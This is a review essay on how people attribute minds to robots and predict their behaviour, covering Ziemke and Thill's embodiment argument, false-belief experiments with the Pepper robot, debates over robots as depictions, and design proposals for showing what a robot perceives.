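Ziemke and Thill think people commonly explain a robot's behaviour by its mental states "without reflecting on the reality of those states". Someone who has just described a robot in mental terms may therefore deny that it has a mind when asked directly. People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. In one study they cite, people given the choice preferred to say that a robot had "identified" the location of a box, a less mental description than saying it "knew" where the box was.

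This may be one reason researchers disagree about what people attribute to robots. Thellman and Ziemke cite one study in which people attributed memory and planning to robots but not fear or pain. In another study, participants attributed neutral experiences to robots, such as seeing red, but not pleasant or unpleasant states, such as feeling pain or anger.

Thellman and Ziemke propose testing how people predict a robot's behaviour instead of asking them about its mind, using a task that psychologists developed to study children. Suppose a robot sees someone put a cup in the left-hand cupboard and then leaves the room, and someone else moves the cup to the right-hand cupboard. A person who expects the robot to look in the left-hand cupboard is relying on a false belief they attribute to the robot, since the cup is now on the right. The test shows whether attributing mental states helps people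 predict the robot, but not whether they think its beliefs are real. Thellman and Ziemke consider that question irrelevant to the prediction, and they knew of no evidence that people's views on it affect their ability to predict behaviour.

Separating attribution from belief so sharply is open to a philosophical objection. If attributing a desire to a robot means believing that it has one, nobody can attribute the desire without holding the belief. If it only means saying that the robot has a desire, the two are easy to separate, but then an observer who says nothing attributes nothing. Someone who says that a robot lawn mower "wants" to go home might mean it literally, or might be using shorthand for a low battery reading, joining in a child's game, or adopting a convenient assumption. These people would all give the same answer in a questionnaire, but they might disagree about whether it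 is cruel to leave the mower out in the rain. That is a good reason to study what people believe about robot minds, even if those beliefs turn out not to improve anyone's predictions.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs can affect other parts of an interaction. Datteri describes experiments by Wiese and colleagues and by Desideri and colleagues, who told some participants that a human controlled a robotic face and others that an algorithm did. The face's gaze had a stronger effect on people's attention when the experimenters had told them that a human controlled it. Datteri notes that the experimenters did not check whether their instructions had changed how participants thought about the face. Participants who believed that a human was in control could also attribute a mind to that human, so the result does not show what happens when someone believes that the robot itself has one.

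Datteri's main criticism is that such research tests whether people ascribe mental states to a robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them, which is the other half of the intentional stance. Datteri argues that people can do either without the other. They may think that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen, yet expect it to follow a fixed rule, such as turning towards whichever room contains the dock. A robot following that rule will often behave as a rational agent would. But if a bin blocks the kitchen door, an observer who thinks the robot is rational may expect it to look for another way in, while one who expects it to follow the rule may predict that it will keep bumping into the bin. Conversely, an observer can treat a machine's behaviour as the best way to achieve its purpose without ascribing any mental states to it,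 as one might with a thermostat.

The difference could matter at a pedestrian crossing, where someone may attribute to a self-driving car a desire not to hurt people but still hesitate to step out because they doubt it will act sensibly on that desire. Datteri's criticism also applies to the kitchen study. The students rated Ellis's intentions and goals, but nobody asked them what Ellis would do next or whether that would be reasonable. Thellman and colleagues concluded that people's intentional stance towards the robot was "very similar" to their stance towards the human, but it is safest to read this as a conclusion about the mental states people attributed to each.

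The evidence also doesn't show that people credit robots with the kind of embodiment that Ziemke and Thill say they lack. Thellman and colleagues asked about intentions, control and causes. Krach and colleagues asked about fun, intelligence, competitiveness and friendliness, and about how human the two robots looked. Neither group asked whether participants thought that a robot was alive or that its body maintained itself. To infer that people who attribute intentions to a robot also attribute a living body to it, we would have to assume that they mean their attributions literally and that they think only living things can have intentions. The second assumption is close to a premise of Ziemke's own argument, but there is little reason to think that students looking at a picture of a robot with a mop would share it. Viewers can easily work out what Donald Duck wants, for example, even though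 he is a drawing.

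## What should people expect of robots, and how should robots be designed?

Ziemke and Thill did not specify the implications for social interaction in their 2014 abstract. Nine years later, in *Understanding Social Robots*, Ziemke described one implication, that a robot may share a physical environment with people without sharing their perceptual and social world. For instance, a robotic lawn mower and a child can be in the same garden while the mower registers the child only as an obstacle, or not at all.

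Ziemke argues that people therefore have to interpret the machine as an intentional agent, because that is how they understand and anticipate its behaviour, while keeping in mind that its intentionality is fundamentally different from that of a living body. He calls the first a "suspension of disbelief", the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge's phrase for a reader's willingness to accept a fiction for a while, and the second a "suspension of belief". He thinks research on embodied AI and social robotics has dealt with this combination only superficially.

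The 2023 wording is milder than the 2014 wording. Ziemke grants, at least for the sake of argument, that mowers and self-driving cars "might be considered to have some form of artificial intentionality". This is compatible with the earlier claim that robots have nothing close to human intentionality. The practical advice depends only on the milder claim, since people can misjudge a robot whether its intentionality is missing or just different.

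### Facing an object and seeing it

Suppose a humanoid robot is wiping a kitchen table that has a glass vase on it. Its owner sees that the robot's face is turned towards the vase, assumes the robot will wipe around it, and takes out the rubbish. The robot's arm then sweeps the vase onto the floor.

The owner relied on assumptions that would have been fairly safe with a human helper. A person who faces a vase in good light will see it, know it is there, and try not to break it. Any of these assumptions can fail with a robot. Its "eyes" may not be cameras. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, point out that Nao, a small humanoid robot, has eyes in the usual place but sees through cameras in its mouth and forehead. Even if the cameras capture the vase, the software may fail to distinguish clear glass from the table behind it. Or the software may identify the vase, but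 the wiping program doesn't use that information.

The owner predicted the robot's behaviour by suspending disbelief. It would have been hard to predict otherwise, since hardly anyone can work out a robot's next movement from its circuits and code. Suspending belief would have meant asking whether the robot saw what a person would have seen. The owner already knew that the robot was a machine, but to answer that question also needed to know what this particular machine could detect.

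The example also shows that the practical problem has only a loose connection to the robot's lack of a living body. A robot with better sensors and software would leave the vase intact even if it had no intentionality. A dog has a living body, but its owner still has to learn that it detects far more smells than people do and sees fewer colours. Ziemke could reply that people and dogs share hunger, pain and fear, which gives people a reliable starting point for understanding dogs, while a robot's resemblance to a person may be only superficial. That seems right, but it makes the living body only one of several sources of good predictions.

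Thellman and Ziemke name the owner's difficulty in the title of their paper, *The Perceptual Belief Problem*. People often cannot judge what a robot knows about its surroundings because most don't understand how it perceives. This makes it harder to talk with the robot about objects or adapt to events together.

### A ball behind a curtain

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, measured such expectations in 155 people with a version of the false-belief task they had recommended a year earlier. Participants watched videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, answered questions about a ball's location by pointing to one of two containers. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other container. An eye tracker recorded which of Pepper's arms participants looked at before it pointed, as a sign of what they expected.

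When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 participants who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the old location, apparently assuming that, like a person, it couldn't see through the curtain. When the curtain was transparent, four expected the old location and six the new one, so there was no clear tendency to credit the robot with human-like sight. With only ten such glances, the experiment could have detected only a very strong tendency. These expectations weren't mistakes about the robot in the videos, which had no working vision, but Thellman and Ziemke argue that they would have been mistakes about a robot whose sight differs from a human's.

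In another version, the containers made distinctive noises, from which a person behind the opaque curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that participants expected the robot to work this out too, and take this as evidence of strong human-centred assumptions. But according to their results section, all eight participants who looked at an arm looked at the one on the side of the ball's old location. By the logic of the experiment, that would mean they thought the robot had not worked it out. Unless the results section misreports which arm they looked at, the result contradicts the conclusion.

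The participants who had seen the opaque or transparent curtain then watched further rounds in which the robot did not behave as if it saw like a human. It pointed correctly from behind the opaque curtain and incorrectly from behind the transparent one. The share of correct predictions rose from 26% in the first round to 64% in the second and then stayed at roughly 70%, so most of the improvement came after a single surprise. Participants may not have learned much about the robot's vision, however, because a simple rule such as "it always gets it right" would have predicted its pointing just as well.

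Thellman and Ziemke also tried telling people about the robot's abilities in advance, for example that it could see through structures that are opaque to humans. People who were told predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for those who were not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might be of limited value, which may be too pessimistic. The information did significantly improve predictions about the opaque curtain, and the overall comparison used only 74 predictions, so a larger study might well find that telling people in advance helps.

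The study shows how a wrong assumption about a robot's senses leads to a wrong prediction. It does not show what happens when someone acts on that prediction, because the participants only watched videos. Thellman and Ziemke expect similar results in live encounters, especially brief ones in which people have no time to test the robot, but they say this needs more evidence.

### Do people need reminding that a robot is a machine?

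In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the human-robot interaction researcher Kerstin Fischer argue that people already combine the two attitudes that Ziemke asks for. In their view, people take a social robot to be a depiction of an agent, much like a hand puppet. People can think about the physical machine, its features that represent something, and the character they are supposed to imagine.

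Clark and Fischer describe an encounter between three Danish adults and Smooth, an armless robot that serves drinks. Smooth offered them water in English and said "Cheers!" One of the three, whom they call Beth, raised her glass slightly and answered "Cheers." Then she tilted her head towards her friends and spoke to them in Danish while still looking at the robot, which would have been very rude in front of a person. Clark and Fischer infer that she treated Smooth as a social agent one moment and as an object the next.

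This account doesn't contradict the 2014 claim. In their reply to critics, Clark and Fischer define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans, so a robot can only depict one. But their account makes the claim less important in practice. If people separate the character from the machine as easily as they do at a puppet show, they hardly need to be taught to suspend belief. However, the owner of the vase could have made that separation and still lost the vase, because people can know the character from the machine without knowing what the machine detects. The depiction can even mislead them about this, as Nao's eyes do.

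Ziemke and Thellman raised a related objection in their commentary on the article. A pedestrian at a crossing may wonder whether a driverless car has seen them, and it seems more natural to say that they are interacting with the car than with an imagined character. Clark and Fischer reply that this isn't a social interaction, because the car and the pedestrian try to predict each other without communicating. They add that the pedestrian would deny that the car could *literally* see anyone. This defends the depiction account by narrowing its scope, but the pedestrian still needs to know whether the car has detected them, even if "see" is a metaphor.

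In *People treat social robots as real social agents*, Eng, Chi and Gray (2023) think that the idea of depiction explains little once people are face to face with a robot. Visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolf is an actor, but they still scream when it chases them. Eng and colleagues cite an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. Experimenters told participants to switch off a robotic cat, which they said would erase its memories and personality. The cat pleaded with the participants, who bargained with it and apologised. In another experiment, people went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line.

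Clark and Fischer respond that depictions often cause real emotions. Clark himself sometimes shouts warnings at characters in crime films. They add that a theatre audience may be shocked when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but nobody calls for help. A similar test might separate the two accounts for robots. If a robot collapsed and groaned, most people would presumably look for a technician, not a doctor. The evidence Eng and colleagues cite therefore doesn't show that people believe robots are living agents, but it does suggest that knowing otherwise may have little effect on people's immediate reactions. Eng and colleagues' view doesn't affect the 2014 claim, since it concerns only how people treat robots. If their view is correct, the claim matters more in practice, because people will find it hard to suspend belief just when they need to.

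In another commentary on Clark and Fischer, Frank Förster, Frank Broz and Mark Neerincx describe a case that suggests the same thing. They asked a participant to teach the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike humanoid, as if it were a two-year-old. At first he said things like "you don't like the shape". In the second session he switched to single words, which he thought would suit the robot's learning algorithm, and he mostly kept this up for several sessions. But when Deechee started saying "done", he told it that "well done" was something *he* said. Förster and colleagues think that automatic reactions briefly overcame his decision to treat Deechee as a machine. This is only one person, and he had been asked to imagine a child, but it shows how suspension of belief might lapse even in someone who is trying to maintain it.

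People also respond to robots differently. One of Beth's companions inspected the back of the robot, while the other stood back and watched from the corner of his eye. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes several attitudes people may take to robots' mental states, including realism, fictionalism and agnosticism. Clark and Fischer's account fits fictionalists best, but a designer has to expect people with all three attitudes in the same room.

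### Moral standing, and the word "understand"

Some philosophers think that how people should treat a robot doesn't depend on its inner properties. David Gunkel argues that moral standing arises in social relations, and Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, attributes to Mark Coeckelbergh the similar view that social relations and appearances can shape moral consideration. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Ziemke and Thill say about robots' bodies, because it denies only that the lack of a living body settles what people owe to robots. The view also has little bearing on Ziemke's practical advice, which is about predicting robots, because people need to know whether the robot in the kitchen has detected the vase however they regard the robot.

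Design also poses a problem for the relational view. If relations and appearances can give a robot moral standing, a manufacturer might increase its products' standing by giving them bigger eyes. Küçükuncular cites a related warning by Abeba Birhane and colleagues against mistaking human projections for moral status. Relational thinkers can answer that people never observe anyone's inner properties directly and have always had to rely on appearances. That is a reason for caution in denying moral standing, but it doesn't show that appearances create it.

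Fuchs (2022), in *Understanding Sophia?*, starts from the living body, as Ziemke does, but reaches a harsher conclusion about interaction. He distinguishes understanding how something works from understanding *someone*, which means grasping what they say and do as an expression of their intentions, beliefs and feelings. Understanding someone requires what he calls conviviality, a shared form of life that includes birth, hunger, sleep and death. Robots do not share it, so he considers talk of understanding them in this sense a category mistake. He cites Ziemke's 2020 article *Understanding Robots* as one example of such talk.

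Yet Fuchs also draws on a 2001 paper by Ziemke and Noel Sharkey when he argues that sensors, motors and a digital model of itself give a robot only a "mechanistic embodiment". He thus supports the 2014 claim and goes further, arguing that artificial systems can never meet the conditions for subjectivity. He and Ziemke disagree partly over what "understanding" means. Thellman and Ziemke study people's understanding of robots by testing whether people can predict what robots will do, which doesn't require a shared form of life. This isn't quite an engineer's understanding either, because a person can learn that a robot sees through curtains without knowing how.

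The rest of the disagreement is practical. Fuchs accepts that people usually treat robots as agents in an "as-if" spirit, but he thinks they lose sight of this as machines become more lifelike. When the humanoid robot Sophia says it is happy, listeners have to make an effort to remember that nobody is there to feel happy. Ziemke considers suspending disbelief a necessary part of dealing with robots, while Fuchs thinks it draws people into illusion. If Fuchs is right about the effect of lifelike machines, the difference between robots and living beings matters even more in practice than Ziemke thinks.

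### What designers can do

Ziemke's proposals mainly concern showing people what a robot perceives. In their paper on the perceptual belief problem, Thellman and Ziemke say that designers should shape interactions so that people understand what a robot knows about the objects and events around it. In the curtain study they also mention "white-cane solutions", presumably signals that reveal a limitation, as a white cane shows others that its user sees poorly. Their results suggest that a demonstration might work better than a written notice. For example, a new robot could try to find a glass on a table and visibly fail. In their commentary on Clark and Fischer, Wrede, Vollmer and Krach similarly suggest that designers could use breakdowns, such as a robot falling over or shutting down, because people then stop playing along and start reasoning about the machine.

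Others focus on making a robot's intentions visible. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes legible movements, which help an observer infer the robot's goal, from predictable ones, which match what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. If a robot is reaching for the left of two neighbouring cups, the most predictable movement may be a straight line, but an arc that starts well to the left would reveal its choice sooner. Legible movement shows what the robot is trying to do, but not what it has overlooked, such as a vase it is about to knock over.

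Designers could also make robots less human-like. Fuchs wants to prevent artificial systems from being systematically presented as if they had subjectivity, and asks for more careful language about them. His position would count against a robot that says it is happy. In another commentary on Clark and Fischer, the psychiatrist Kai Vogeley argues that the more realistic artificial agents become, the more people need reminding that the agents are artificial. Thellman and Ziemke planned to investigate how a less human-like appearance affects people's expectations, but they don't recommend one in the curtain study.

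Companies may have reasons to do the opposite. Eng and colleagues cite a study at a hotel staffed by robots, where people liked the robots more and forgave their mistakes more readily when they thought the robots could feel. But they also cite evidence that human-like robots seem less uncanny when people think the robots feel less. Whether it helps for a robot to seem to have feelings therefore depends on the robot and on what its owner wants from it.

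Kerstin Fischer defends human-like cues for a different reason. In *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be*, she argues that people use social signals, including displays of emotion, to coordinate what they do together. Robots lack the experiences behind these displays, but much human emotional expression is also conventional. A waiter's smile tells customers that they may order, whatever the waiter feels. Fischer concludes that robots need these signals for long-term collaboration, and that the ethical question is which kinds of collaboration people want. Ziemke's account allows for such cues, since people have to treat a robot as an agent to anticipate what it will do, but he adds that they must remember how it differs from them.

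These proposals conflict less if designers tie each cue to a real ability. Designers could make the robot in the kitchen turn its face only towards objects it had detected. The owner would then have had good reason to move the vase before leaving. The robot should also be safe when people misread it. Küçükuncular stresses that failures of embodied robots can cause immediate bodily harm, and calls for fail-safe design and controls that let people intervene in time. An arm that stops at the first light touch could protect a vase or a child even if nobody in the room knows what the robot can see.
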